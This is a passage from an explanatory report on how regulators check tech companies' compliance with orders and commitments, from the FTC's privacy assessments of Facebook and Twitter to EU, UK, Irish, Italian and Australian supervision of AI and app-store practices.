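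Hearth could weaken the check without lying. It could appoint a firm known to be lenient, which might soften its findings to get hired again. It could limit the check to its website and leave out its app. It could show the checker totals but not the answers themselves. The checker might also rely on a signed statement from Hearth's managers that they had tested the live version.

### The FTC's privacy assessments

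The FTC has used outside assessors in privacy cases for more than a decade. In 2012 it alleged that Facebook had told users they could limit who saw their information, even though app developers could still obtain it. Facebook signed a consent order that required a "comprehensive privacy program" and an outside assessment of it every two years.

FTC officials expected these assessments to be thorough. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, quotes David Vladeck, then head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, as saying that auditors would "make sure they are actually meeting the commitments". James Kohm, of the FTC's enforcement division, predicted that an assessment might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. He did not want an assessor who would rubber-stamp a company's procedures.

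The arrangement suited an agency with a small budget because the company hired the assessor. The Daily Herald reported that companies chose their own reviewers, and sometimes the criteria, subject to FTC approval. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the newspaper that the country had been trying to do this "on the cheap".

Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy programme. Facebook (2015) told the FTC in a letter that the programme consisted of nine "assertions", or statements by management about what the programme achieves, supported by 61 controls. A control is a policy or procedure, such as privacy training for new employees, meant to reduce a risk. PwC tested the controls and gave an opinion on whether they worked.

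### PwC's opinion and Cambridge Analytica

PwC's report of 12 April 2017 covered the two years to 11 February 2017. It concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" of protecting users' information, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018).

By then the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the personal data of 87 million Facebook users, according to the privacy group EPIC (2018). The data had come from a personality quiz on Facebook. Facebook learned of the misuse in 2015, but 9to5Mac noted that it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC or had any duty to do so. EPIC got a redacted copy of PwC's report through a freedom-of-information request.

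If Facebook did not tell PwC about the incident, the assessment shows how much a checker can miss when it relies on the company to disclose problems. If it did, PwC's favourable opinion is harder to defend, because the incident involved sharing data with app developers, the subject of the FTC's original case.

The opinion was also narrower than it sounded, because PwC judged Facebook's privacy programme against the description in "Management's Assertion", which Facebook had written. Such an opinion can be correct even when the programme lacks a control that would have prevented serious harm.

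The assessment's scope was another weakness. In June 2015 FTC staff asked Facebook to have PwC confirm in detail how its assessment had covered each company Facebook had bought in the previous two years. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook passed it on. PwC had left out businesses that Facebook owned but ran independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls. It reasoned that the order required a privacy programme only for Facebook.

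FTC staff raised the subject again in June 2017. Facebook replied that it had added a control for acquisitions in 2015 and that PwC had tested it. PwC's letter, again addressed to Facebook, confirmed that Facebook's description matched the controls in PwC's report. PwC had offered in 2015 to speak to FTC staff directly, but a checker that sends its explanations through the company it is checking gives that company a chance to influence them.

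### Gray's criticism

Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, published her critique in April 2018, weeks after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. Critics of the FTC's system often say that "an assessment is not an audit", a line that Gizmodo traces to the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group. Gray pointed out, more precisely, that Facebook and Google had both chosen an "attestation", a type of audit in which management describes its own system and the auditor gives an opinion on that description. The result can be circular, because the company may assert that its programme is reasonable and the auditor may certify it based on that assertion.

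In one of her examples, an assessor might check that a company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while a more demanding auditor would try to create an account with a weak one. At Hearth, the assessor would confirm that the company has a written procedure for verifying citations, and the auditor would ask the chatbot about tenancy law and look up the cases it cited.

PwC also assessed Google, which had a similar FTC order. Gray found that the assessment covered only seven points, including whether Google had a written privacy programme, employees who worked on it and a process for assessing risks. A company could satisfy all of these and still misuse its customers' data. The public version of Google's 2012 assessment was 22 pages, although it covered products as different as email, search and YouTube. It did not mention the FTC's case accusing Google of misleading users of Apple's Safari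 browser, even though the case and the assessment covered some of the same period.

Gray also objected that the assessments did not appear to trace where users' data went inside the company or which outsiders received it. Without that information, an assessor could hardly tell whether data had reached someone who should not have it. Tracing the data would have been especially useful at Facebook, where it went to outside developers.

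The word "tested" gave little reassurance either. In auditing, asking employees whether they follow a procedure can count as a test. An assessor can therefore truthfully report having tested every control, even if nobody tried to make one fail.

### How strong the criticism is

Gray worked from redacted reports and described her paper as a work in progress. The redacted passages may have contained better tests than the ones she could see. Facebook's letters also show that PwC examined whether particular controls were applied to acquired companies, rather than only confirming that a policy existed. FTC staff read the assessments closely enough to ask about their scope.

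But none of this answers her main objection, that management chose the standard. According to IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*, PwC appeared to concede to The New York Times that an assessment differs from an audit. Hoofnagle had already warned in *Assessing the FTC's Privacy Assessments* that many policymakers wrongly believed the assessments were as rigorous as formal audits.

A weak assessment can do more harm than none, because the company may use it as a defence. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented in the FTC's 2015 case against LifeLock, which sold identity theft protection, arguing that the FTC should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it. That position is fair to a company that relied on an honest expert, but it is much less persuasive if the company chose both the expert and the standard.

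The FTC had already tried several solutions in other cases, as Gray pointed out:

- A 2014 order against the car-loan company Consumer Portfolio Services gave FTC staff access to the monitor's employees and working papers.
- A 2016 order against Herbalife, which sells nutrition products, required its auditor to get the FTC's approval for a work plan and budget. The FTC could also dismiss the auditor.
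- In 2017 the FTC alleged that Upromise, a college-savings company, had broken an earlier order partly by obtaining assessments that were too narrow. Its new order let the FTC approve the scope and design of the assessment in advance.

Gray's most ambitious proposal was for the FTC to hire and direct the assessor while the company paid. This would remove the company's control over the appointment without adding much to the FTC's costs. American law restricts how agencies can use money that Congress has not appropriated, but she argued that this would not prevent the arrangement.

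### The assessor's new role at Facebook

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to a large civil penalty and a new order, which took effect in April 2020 and changed the assessor's duties. The FTC said when it announced the settlement that assessors must gather facts, take samples and run tests themselves, and must not rely primarily on what managers told them. The order also barred Facebook from misleading the assessor and allowed the FTC to remove the assessor.

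Protti (2021), in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, explained on Facebook's behalf that the assessor also had to identify any gaps in the programme, and that the report would go to the FTC, the Justice Department and a privacy committee of Facebook's board. The order required the committee to meet the assessor every quarter, so Facebook's managers were no longer the only people in the company to hear the findings.

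Facebook still chose and paid the assessor. It selected Protiviti, a consulting firm owned by the recruitment company Robert Half (Insurance Journal, 2023). FTC staff and the Justice Department approved the choice.

Protiviti's first report covered the six months to 22 April 2021. Protiviti found the new programme "appropriately comprehensive" and said its main foundations were in place, but it found "gaps and weaknesses" and concluded that "substantial additional work is required". The report was about 230 pages long and differed greatly in tone from PwC's 2017 opinion.

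The public could not tell how good Protiviti's work was. *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* (Swift, 2021) found that the FTC had removed the explanation of the gaps and even the number of documents Protiviti had read. Protiviti wrote that it had tested whether outside apps stayed within their permitted limits, the weakness behind the Cambridge Analytica affair, but the published copy does not show how it tested this. A company spokesman said the redactions protected confidential commercial information. That is a reasonable ground for hiding technical details, but the number of documents seems unlikely to help a competitor.

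### When a gap becomes a breach

Protiviti's findings led to a dispute over how to interpret a checker's criticism. In the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, issued in May 2023, the commissioners treated the number and seriousness of the gaps Protiviti found as evidence that Facebook, by then called Meta, had failed to set up an effective programme. They gave particular weight to the problems with outside developers because problems in the same area had led to the previous case.

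Meta (2024) replied that the order required the assessor to look for gaps, so finding some could not in itself establish a violation. It also argued that Protiviti had measured the programme against professional good practice as well as the order, and that most gaps concerned procedures the order did not require. Meta submitted a report by Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general who had monitored Volkswagen for the Justice Department. Thompson thought the gaps were to be expected in a new programme at such a large company, and that a report that found no gaps would be more worrying.

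This is a good argument against counting gaps. Ten missing signatures on training forms matter less than one fault that sends private data to strangers. An agency that punishes every gap also gives companies a reason to hire assessors who find few. But if Thompson is right that a clean report should raise suspicion, PwC's 2017 opinion should have worried the FTC.

Meta said that it had fixed all the problems from the first report, and that Protiviti's second report, in mid-2023, found no gaps in the vast majority of the programme's safeguards. It complained that the FTC had issued its order a few hours before FTC staff were due to hear a preview of those findings. FTC staff answered Meta's legal arguments in *Complaint Counsel’s Reply to Legal Issues* (2024).

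The first report should have been treated less as a verdict on Meta and more as a baseline. An order can avoid the dispute by setting a deadline for the company to close each serious gap and making a missed deadline a breach. Similarly, in 2016 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered the payments company Dwolla to submit its audit report with a plan for correcting any faults.

The commissioners proposed a much stronger rule for Meta, which would bar the company from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied with the order and had no material gaps. This would give Meta a strong reason to fix problems quickly. It would also put the assessor under great pressure to sign, since a firm that Meta had chosen and was paying could hold up all its new products by refusing. Such a rule would be safer if the agency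 appointed the assessor.

### Faults that Meta found itself

The FTC's 2023 case also relied on several coding errors that no assessor appears to have found. One involved a feature Facebook introduced in April 2018 to stop apps from receiving a user's private information if the person had not used the app for 90 days. In some cases, apps kept receiving it. The FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause* records that a Facebook engineer noticed the fault on 16 June 2020. Facebook told the FTC 13 days later.

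Other errors affected Messenger Kids, a messaging app for children under 13. Facebook had promised that children could talk only to contacts their parents had approved, but some could join group chats and video calls with unapproved contacts. Meta says it found these errors itself and told the FTC before the 2019 settlement.

These faults suggest that a checker cannot replace the company's own engineers, who see the code every day. They are not evidence that Protiviti failed, because they all came to light before its first review period began. Gray proposed giving companies an incentive to report their own violations, such as a lower penalty. Without one, a company has good reason to stay silent, because misuse of data often never becomes public. The 2020 order was stricter and required Facebook to report any incident that compromised the data of 500 or more users.

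For Hearth, this would mean reporting any serious fault its engineers found between the scheduled tests. A chatbot might pass the 2,000-question test in June and start giving made-up eviction deadlines in July.

### The Google search committee

The American case over Google's search engine revived the model used for Microsoft. Federal judge Amit Mehta had ruled that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search. His 2025 remedies require Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. They also create a technical committee to help the government and the states enforce the judgment. Its members must be experts in fields such as software engineering, AI and data privacy, with no conflicts of interest.

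The judge settled the committee's details only in December 2025, so by late 2026 the committee could have worked under them for a year at most, which is too short a time to judge its design. In the Microsoft case, more than three years passed before the rewrite began.

### What the comparison can show

The table compares the earlier checkers. It lists the FTC's assessor twice because the 2020 order changed the role so much, and omits the Google search committee because of its short history.

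| Checker | Who appointed it | Who paid | Access to raw data or code | Own tests | Public reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC assessor under the 2012 order (PwC) | Facebook, with FTC approval | Facebook | Company records, for the controls in scope | Tested Facebook's own controls | Heavily redacted |
| FTC assessor under the 2020 order (Protiviti) | Facebook, with approval from FTC staff and the Justice Department | Facebook | Company documents and staff | Yes, as the order required | Heavily redacted |
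| Guidehouse | Meta, with the Justice Department's consent | Meta | Totals for each advertisement; no data on individual users | Invented data, but no test advertisements | Yes, up to 2024 |
| Microsoft's Technical Committee | Each side chose one member, and those two chose a third | Microsoft | Windows source code | Yes, by building software from the documents | Findings appeared in public court reports |
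| Privacy Sandbox trustee (ING Bank) | Google, with CMA approval | Google | Google's internal controls on data | Checked compliance but did not have to test the new tools | Summaries in the CMA's reports |

The Microsoft committee, which worked for the plaintiffs, found by far the most faults and had the best access and the most freedom to run tests. Guidehouse had much less access but still found a fault in Meta's sampling software by using invented data. In both cases the checker learned more by running tests than by reading the company's account. Imana and colleagues recommend that a reviewer like Guidehouse also buy test advertisements to check the numbers Meta supplies.

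Facebook chose and paid both FTC assessors, and the public saw only redacted reports from both, yet PwC gave a favourable opinion and Protiviti listed many gaps. The obvious difference is that the second order told the assessor to look for gaps and do its own testing. This suggests that clear instructions can partly make up for the weakness of a company-appointed checker. But Protiviti was also a different firm, examining a newly built programme after a scandal that had made a lenient report much riskier for the assessor.

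The company paid the checker in every case, so payment cannot explain why some checkers found more than others. All five might still have been tougher if an agency had paid them, but the table has no agency-paid checker to compare them with.

The number of faults found is also a poor measure of a checker's quality. Microsoft's committee read thousands of pages of technical documents, where mistakes are plentiful and easy to recognise. ING was looking for misuse of data and favouritism, which may have been rare. A low count from ING could mean that Google behaved well or that ING missed something. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of access from the effects of appointment, skill, time or the kind of fault involved.

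An agency could measure a checker's ability more directly by planting errors. Before Hearth's first report, the agency could prepare 200 chatbot answers, put invented cases in 20 of them and ask the proposed checker to find them. A firm that found 19 would be a better choice than one that found 8, regardless of who was paying. The exercise would show whether the firm could recognise the failure it was supposed to report, but not whether it would resist pressure from Hearth.

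## Supervision without a court order

An agency can also ask for changes and reports without making a binding order or accepting formal commitments. Suppose the agency investigating Hearth writes in March to ask the company to reduce its invented cases and send figures by 30 June. The agency adds that it may open a formal case if the figures are poor. Hearth agrees by email, and the two sides could settle this in a week.

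If Hearth then sends nothing, the agency would have to prove that the chatbot itself broke the law, as it would have had to in March. The strength of such a promise depends on the agency's formal powers and on whether Hearth believes the agency would use them.

### Ireland's reserve powers

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead EU privacy regulator for many large technology companies, because their European headquarters are in Ireland. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary arrangement, separate from formal inquiries, that lets the DPC influence a product's design before the company starts using people's data. Between 2021 and 2025, the DPC discussed about 180 AI products and services with their developers, and most discussions ended in recommendations (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

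The main advantage is timing. A company can redesign an objection form cheaply before launch, whereas a formal inquiry may end years after the company has trained its model. The DPC credits the arrangement with significant improvements in areas such as transparency and the protection of children. That is the regulator's assessment of its own work, and the number of recommendations does not show how many were followed.

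The DPC went beyond recommendations in August 2024, when it asked Ireland's High Court to stop X, formerly Twitter, from using public posts to train its AI tool Grok. William Fry's *Firm but fair DPC publishes 2024 annual report* notes that the DPC had never used this power before. X promised the court that it would suspend its use of certain data. That promise was binding, unlike a response to a recommendation, and X later agreed to keep to its terms permanently.

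The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that the DPC opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' data for AI training and fined TikTok €530 million for sending users' data to China. These more formal steps give companies some reason to take the DPC's recommendations seriously.

### Meta's evaluation of its own safeguards

In May 2025 Meta was about to start training its AI on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of European users. After discussions with the DPC, it agreed to give users clearer notices and an easier objection form, and to update its protective measures and risk assessments. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta would use the public posts of anyone who had not objected before 27 May. Privacy authorities in Belgium, the Netherlands and Hamburg had warned users to object if they did not want their posts used.

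The DPC also required Meta to report by October on the "efficacy and appropriateness" of its safeguards, according to its *DPC statement on Meta AI*. This means showing more than that the safeguards were implemented. Meta could show that it had carried out its promise by sending a picture of the new form, but to show that the form worked, it would need to know how many people saw the notice, how many tried to object and how many gave up halfway.

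The DPC described the report as part of its monitoring, and did not find that Meta had broken the law. The GDPR lets an authority order a company to supply information, so if Meta had refused to answer, the DPC could have compelled it to. The DPC would have found it harder to penalise Meta for a weak evaluation, because its statement set no figure for how well the safeguards had to work.

The report was also due about five months after the deadline for objecting. Suppose Meta had discovered in October that a fault had stopped 50,000 people from submitting the form. Their posts might already have been used to train a model. Heaton (2026) points out in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that the UK's data protection regulator accepts that removing a person's details from a trained model is still an open problem. The evaluation could have improved the next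 round of training but would have come too late for those 50,000 people. A trial of the form with a few thousand users before 27 May would have protected them better.

Neither Meta nor the DPC appears to have published the evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta measured the effect of its safeguards or only described them. The DPC could have released a summary with the number of objections and the main faults without revealing anything useful to Meta's competitors.

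The Data Protection Commission (DPC) placed the same duty on LinkedIn. It gave the company five months from the start of processing to report, according to the *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training*. Making the same request of several companies is sensible because the DPC can compare their answers, but the public can't do so unless the DPC publishes them.

More recent promises concern AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, such as answering email. Several companies had planned to train their models on private messages that these agents could read. The DPC told them that such training would break the GDPR, and on 4 December 2026 it announced that they had committed not to do it.

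This promise is much clearer than a promise to "reduce" something, because any training on private messages would break it. But outsiders would struggle to detect a breach. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) notes that people who write to someone with an agent probably do not know that the agent can read their messages. They are therefore unlikely to complain, so the DPC will have to look for breaches itself. The DPC did not name the companies, which makes it harder for their employees or researchers to help.

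### Ten developers in the UK

In 2025 the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) began a larger programme of this kind, supervising developers of foundation models. These are large general-purpose models that companies use to build chatbots and other products. The ICO chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their UK market share and their use of higher-risk training data (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

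On 8 October 2026 the regulator announced results for ten of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. By then the regulator was legally the Information Commission, which had taken over the ICO's functions and powers on 30 September, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Most people still call it the ICO.

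Under the changes, developers would explain more clearly how they use people's data, make it easier for people to exercise their rights, and check their own safeguards more strictly. The ICO announced that the companies had "made, or committed to make" these changes. That phrase covers both finished work and promises, so the total of ten companies does not show how much had already changed by October.

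Anyone can read a new privacy notice on the day it appears, but to check whether a developer is testing its safeguards more strictly, as promised, the ICO needs to know which tests the developer ran before, which it runs now and what they found. The ICO says it is monitoring whether the companies do what they promised.

UK data protection law binds all ten companies, but the commitments do not seem to have legal force of their own. If a company dropped its promised changes, the ICO would have to show that the company's conduct broke the law before it could issue an enforcement notice. If the company then ignored the notice, the ICO could fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

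The ICO also published expectations for developers on five topics, including transparency, the legal basis for using data and people's rights over it (Jameson, in *Mind the gap*). The ICO can hold all ten companies to this common standard. A developer that ignored the expectations would find it harder to argue later that it did not know what the ICO wanted.

The ICO believes current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with the law at all. It has raised this with the government because it thinks ministers, regulators and industry need to solve the problem together. Its candour is useful, but it may also weaken supervision by making the threat of enforcement less credible. A developer could reasonably doubt that the ICO would punish it for a problem the ICO itself describes as common to the industry.

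The ICO does sometimes use its formal powers. It paused its supervision of the eleventh company, Elon Musk's xAI, after opening an investigation into Grok. That investigation was still under way in October. In its notice, the ICO (2026) said it would examine how people's data had been used to generate sexualised images, and that it had not yet decided whether there was enough evidence of a breach. Because the case concerns a serious and very public harm, it is weak evidence of what the ICO would do if a company quietly missed a promised improvement.

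Critics had already accused the ICO of relying too much on persuasion. In November 2025 the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, coordinated a letter asking members of Parliament to look into a sharp fall in the regulator's formal enforcement. The letter came before the October results and was not specifically about this programme. In the ICO's defence, supervision reached ten developers in about two years, and separate cases against all ten would probably have taken longer.

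That reply depends on whether the changes helped people, which is harder to establish than whether they happened. The ICO's *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) describes earlier changes by Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta and estimates that 18 million people in the UK use AI, all of whom would benefit. That figure includes everyone who might benefit and does not measure how many of them read a clearer notice or successfully objected to the use of their data.

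### Italy's dated demands on OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was much more forceful with OpenAI in 2023. The Garante is separate from the AGCM, which handled the DeepSeek case. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. On 11 April the Garante listed the conditions for lifting the order, with a deadline for each.

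| Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI had to do |
|---|---|
| 30 April | Explain its use of data; state a valid legal basis for training; let people correct or delete false information about themselves and object to the use of their data; ask users their age |
| 15 May | Start an information campaign in the Italian media, agreed with the Garante |
| 31 May | Submit a plan for verifying users' ages |
| 30 September | Have age verification in place |

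These demands were binding orders under the GDPR. OpenAI also had a strong commercial reason to act quickly, since it could not offer ChatGPT in Italy until it satisfied the Garante. It restored the service on 28 April, 29 days after the ban.

The Garante's condition on false information required OpenAI to let people correct what ChatGPT got wrong about them, or have it deleted if correction was not technically feasible. OpenAI replied that it could not yet correct such errors, and offered deletion. The condition was sensible because it secured a specific change without requiring OpenAI to solve hallucination. However, people could use this remedy only after discovering an error, and it did not make further errors less likely.

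In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, partly because the company had not carried out the information campaign as ordered. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. By then, most of the first set of changes had been in place for almost three years. The temporary loss of a market seems to have achieved more than the fine in this case, but an agency can threaten this only if it is prepared to take a popular service away from its users.

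### Apple's and Google's app stores

In February 2026, Britain's CMA proposed to rely on commitments from Apple and Google about their app stores rather than impose rules of conduct. It had the power to impose rules because it had already designated both companies as having "strategic market status" in mobile platforms. Both companies offered to review and rank apps fairly, and not to make unfair use of the data they collect from developers during review. Apple also offered a clearer process for developers who want access to features of its phones.

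These commitments are not legally binding, unlike Google's earlier ones on cookies. If they fail, the CMA can impose a conduct requirement, and it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking that requirement. The CMA would first have to consult on the requirement, so a company that broke its commitments would not face a penalty immediately.

The CMA planned to monitor the commitments with figures such as the number of apps each store approves and rejects, review times, the number of developer complaints, and the outcomes of requests for access to phone features. These are useful because the companies can measure them the same way every month, but an overall figure can hide the unfairness that worries the CMA.

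Suppose a store reviews 1,000 apps and approves 950, or 95%. If 100 of those apps compete with the store owner's products and the store approves only 60 of them, the approval rate is 60% for rival apps and almost 99% for the rest. The CMA would need separate figures for competing apps to notice the difference. It would also need to read some of the rejections, since the rival apps might have been worse.

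A store could similarly shorten its review times by rejecting difficult apps quickly and making developers resubmit them. The CMA could prevent this by measuring the time from a developer's first submission to the final decision.

### Six-monthly reports in Australia

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, relies more heavily on publication. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, the commissioner can send a company a legal notice with questions about how it protects users, and the company must answer or face a penalty. This transparency duty comes from the statute rather than from the settlement of a case, and it requires a company to describe its safeguards but not to improve them.

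In July 2024 the commissioner sent notices to Apple, Discord, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Skype, Snap and WhatsApp. Each had to report every six months for two years on how it dealt with child sexual abuse material. The commissioner then published summaries comparing the companies.

An earlier round of one-off notices provides a rough baseline. In December 2022 the commissioner reported that Apple did not search for known abuse images stored in iCloud, and that Microsoft searched for them in OneDrive files only when users shared those files. Companies can find such images by comparing a digital fingerprint of each file with a list of fingerprints from known images. This method was already well established when the commissioner was asking companies to use it.

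The first report in the six-monthly series, published in August 2025, showed that serious gaps remained. Several companies still did not check for known abuse images on every part of their services, or use tools to detect abuse in live video. Apple and Google's YouTube could not say how many reports of child sexual abuse they had received from users, or how long they took to respond, so they had no baseline for improving how they handled them.

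The second report, in early 2026, recorded some progress. Microsoft had extended its search for known images in OneDrive, and Snap was responding to user reports faster. Detecting abuse in live video remained a major gap. Companies had improved mostly by applying known methods more widely or handling their workload faster, while live video is a harder technical problem.

Asking the same questions repeatedly makes this kind of comparison possible. Readers of the earlier report knew how long the gap in OneDrive had existed, whereas a single report might have made Microsoft's work on it look like an impressive safeguard. Publication also lets journalists, parents and investors press a company to improve, which the commissioner cannot order through a transparency notice.

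Publication may not fully explain the improvements. Australia also introduced binding industry standards, in force since December 2024, that require many services to detect and remove known abuse material where technically feasible. Microsoft might have extended its searches because of those standards, the public reports or plans it already had. The commissioner could learn more by asking each company when and why it decided on each change, and by requesting internal documents from that time.

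## What follows a missed target or a false report

Australia's eSafety Commissioner can seek a penalty if a company ignores its questions, but not if the answers show no improvement. A binding order lets an agency also act on a lack of progress. Someone must first notice the missed target or false report, and the company may then get a chance to correct it. If it doesn't, the agency can try to reopen the case, seek a fine or a contempt ruling, tighten the terms or stop the product. Agencies often skip some of these steps.

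| Step | Who decides | How long it took in one case |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The company, a checker or an outsider may notice | Microsoft's missing browser screen: 14 months |
| Chance to cure | The agency, unless the order sets the rule | Meta's housing targets: two missed periods (eight months) before a formal dispute |
| Reopening the case | The agency in the EU and Italy; in dispute in the US | Meta's privacy order: unresolved after three and a half years |
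| Fine | The European Commission itself; a court in FTC cases | Microsoft: eight months after discovery |
| Contempt | A judge | CardFlex: five months after the FTC's request |
| Tighter terms | Both sides by agreement, or whoever has the power to change the order | Facebook: nine months from the 2019 settlement until the new order took effect |
| Stopping the product | The agency or a court, depending on the law | ChatGPT in Italy: unavailable for about four weeks |

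A contempt ruling can come quickly when the duty is clear. CardFlex, a payment processor now called Cliq, agreed in 2015 to a court order limiting the kinds of businesses it could serve. The FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026) records that the agency asked for a contempt ruling in December 2025. In May 2026 the judge held the company and two individuals in contempt and ordered $6.5 million in compensation. This took five months, not counting the time the FTC needed to discover and investigate the breach.

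### Microsoft's missing browser screen

In 2009 Microsoft promised the European Commission that it would show Windows users in the EU a screen offering a choice of web browsers. The Commission made the promise binding until 2014. From March 2010 the screen appeared for people whose default browser was Microsoft's Internet Explorer. By November of that year, users had downloaded 84 million browsers through it, according to SCL's *Microsoft Fined by EU Commission*.

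From May 2011 to July 2012, Microsoft failed to provide the screen with Windows 7 Service Pack 1, an update to its operating system. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2013) reports that 15 million users missed the screen. The Commission had relied on Microsoft's own reports, so the fault went undetected for 14 months. An official could probably have found it much sooner by setting up a computer with the update and looking for the screen.

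The Commission opened an investigation in July 2012, sent Microsoft formal objections in October and fined it €561 million on 6 March 2013. This was the first time it had fined a company for breaking commitments in a competition case.

Microsoft blamed a technical error and took "full responsibility" for it, in a statement reproduced in MSPoweruser's *European Commission Imposes €561 Million Fine On Microsoft For Technical Error*. Microsoft also helped the investigators, which the Commission counted in the company's favour. The law firm Jones Day (2013) calculated that the fine was 1.02% of Microsoft's yearly turnover, or about a tenth of the legal maximum. The fine came to roughly €37 for each user who didn't see the screen.

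Jones Day called the Commission inflexible towards companies that break rules, "whether deliberately or not". Joaquín Almunia, then the competition commissioner, defended the strictness in DW's *EU penalizes Microsoft* (2013), saying that commitments allow rapid solutions but that breaking them is "a very serious infringement". The strict approach was fair in this case because Microsoft had promised to keep showing a screen it already knew how to display, which is much easier than inventing a way to make a chatbot more accurate.

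### Facebook's $5 billion penalty

The FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the agency's 2012 order by misleading users about their control over personal information. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. MPR News (2019) reported that Facebook's 2018 revenue was nearly $56 billion, so the penalty equalled about 33 days of revenue.

If a company with millions of users violated an FTC order, the FTC could argue that each misled user was a separate violation and seek far more than the daily maximum for a single violation.

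The settlement also required Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, to certify personally that the company was complying with its privacy programme. He could face civil or criminal penalties for a false certification. Such a rule gives an executive a good reason to question the engineers before signing. It does not punish an executive who truthfully reports that the company has fallen short.

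### Twitter's $150 million penalty

Twitter accepted an FTC order in 2011 after hackers got into its internal systems. The order required a security programme, an outside assessment every two years and truthful statements about how Twitter protected users' information. But Twitter targeted advertisements using email addresses and phone numbers that people had given it to secure their accounts. Puresource News dates this practice from May 2013 to September 2019.

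X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026) gives the company's account of what followed. Twitter found the problem itself, corrected it and disclosed it publicly in October 2019. The FTC sent about fifteen letters demanding information over the next two years. In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million and accept a new 20-year order. If this account is right, Twitter's own staff found a practice that several rounds of outside assessment had not stopped.

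| Company | Penalty | Share of a year's revenue | Start of breach to penalty | Discovery to penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (2013) | €561 million | 1.02% | 22 months | 8 months |
| Facebook (2019) | $5 billion | About 9% | About four years, counting from when it learned of the Cambridge Analytica misuse | 16 months after the scandal became public |
| Twitter (2022) | $150 million | About 3% | Nine years | 31 months after its public disclosure |

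Comparing a penalty with one year's revenue can make it look larger than it is, because the company may have benefited from the breach for much longer. Twitter's practice lasted more than six years, so the penalty came to about $24 million for each year. Twitter's revenue over the whole period was about $14.6 billion. If the extra data had raised that revenue by 2%, the practice would have earned Twitter almost twice the penalty. The real gain may have been smaller, and Twitter also bore the cost of the new order.

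### The dispute over Meta's order

Facebook agreed to a tighter FTC order in its 2019 settlement. In May 2023, the FTC tried to tighten the order again without the consent of the company, now called Meta. It relied on both the gaps Facebook's assessor had found and the faults in Messenger Kids. It proposed to halt new products until the assessor approved the privacy programme, and to ban Meta from using minors' data for advertising or algorithms.

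Meta challenged the move in two lawsuits. In the first, it argued that the FTC's procedure was unconstitutional. In March 2024 an appeals court refused to halt the FTC while that case continued, and held that none of Meta's five arguments was likely to succeed (Fortune, 2024). A judge put that first lawsuit on hold in July 2025 because the second would probably resolve the matter, according to Mealey's *Judge Stays FTC, Meta Dispute Over Privacy Consent Order Changes* (2025).

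The other lawsuit concerns who may change the order. Federal judge Timothy Kelly approved the settlement in April 2020 with the FTC's order attached, and Meta argued that only the court could revise the order after that. MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions* explains that Kelly first ruled that he had no jurisdiction over the agreement with the FTC. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Facebook, Inc* (2025) reversed that ruling in May 2025, and the case went back to Kelly. Four months earlier, the FTC (2025) had decided that it had the power to modify consent orders, subject to the outcome of that appeal.

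In April 2026, the government replied that Meta had settled knowing that a statute lets the FTC modify its own orders, subject to later court review, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reported that Meta's lawyer was still telling the judge in November that the court had exclusive jurisdiction. The 2020 order therefore remains in force without the terms that the FTC proposed in 2023.

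Meta has a fair point that companies will be less willing to settle if an agency can change the terms later. But an order that nobody can tighten for years is a poor fit for a technology that changes every few months. The settlement could have avoided much of this dispute by stating who could add terms and what evidence they would need.

### X's request to end its order

Twitter became part of X Corp. after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. On 15 May 2026 X asked the FTC to cancel the 2022 order, or at least to end it in 2026. It argued that the people responsible for the old failures had left and that privacy laws already required most of what the order did. X also cited its outside assessor, FTI Consulting, which found no material breach in the two years to May 2025.

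X put the cost of compliance at close to $17 million since 2022. That is a little over $4 million a year, or less than a thousandth of Twitter's 2021 revenue. The argument about duplication also weakens the complaint about cost, because if other laws require the same work, X would have to keep paying for much of it after the order ended.

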